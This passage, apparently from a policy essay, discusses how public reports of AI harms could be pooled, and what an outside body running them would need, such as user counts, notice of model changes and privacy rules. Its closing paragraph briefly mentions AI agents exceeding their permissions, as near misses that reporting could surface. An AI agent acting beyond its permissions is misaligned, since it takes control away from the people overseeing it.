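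A company that administers the reports can check them against its own records and fix the model quickly, but it can also ignore an embarrassing pattern or keep it secret. An outside administrator can go to the press or the courts, but may have only the reports to work from. It may also run out of money, since foundations fund many such projects. UberCheats, a browser extension praised for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

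For frontier models, an outside body would work best if companies had to tell it when they changed a model and how many people used it. It would need the user numbers because 1,000 reports from 10,000 users suggest a much more common problem than 1,000 reports from 100 million. It would need to accept reports in many languages and from people who had never used the model, such as someone the police visited because of a false tip. It would also need strict rules on who could read the reports, since useful ones may include private conversations. Companies would have to respond publicly to any pattern it found.

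Pooled reports would give scattered people some influence over how the problem is framed, because each person decides what seems harmful enough to report. They can't give a company or government experience of a catastrophe before it happens, but they could reveal near misses, as confidential reports from pilots and others do in aviation, if people who saw an AI agent exceed its permissions had somewhere to report it.
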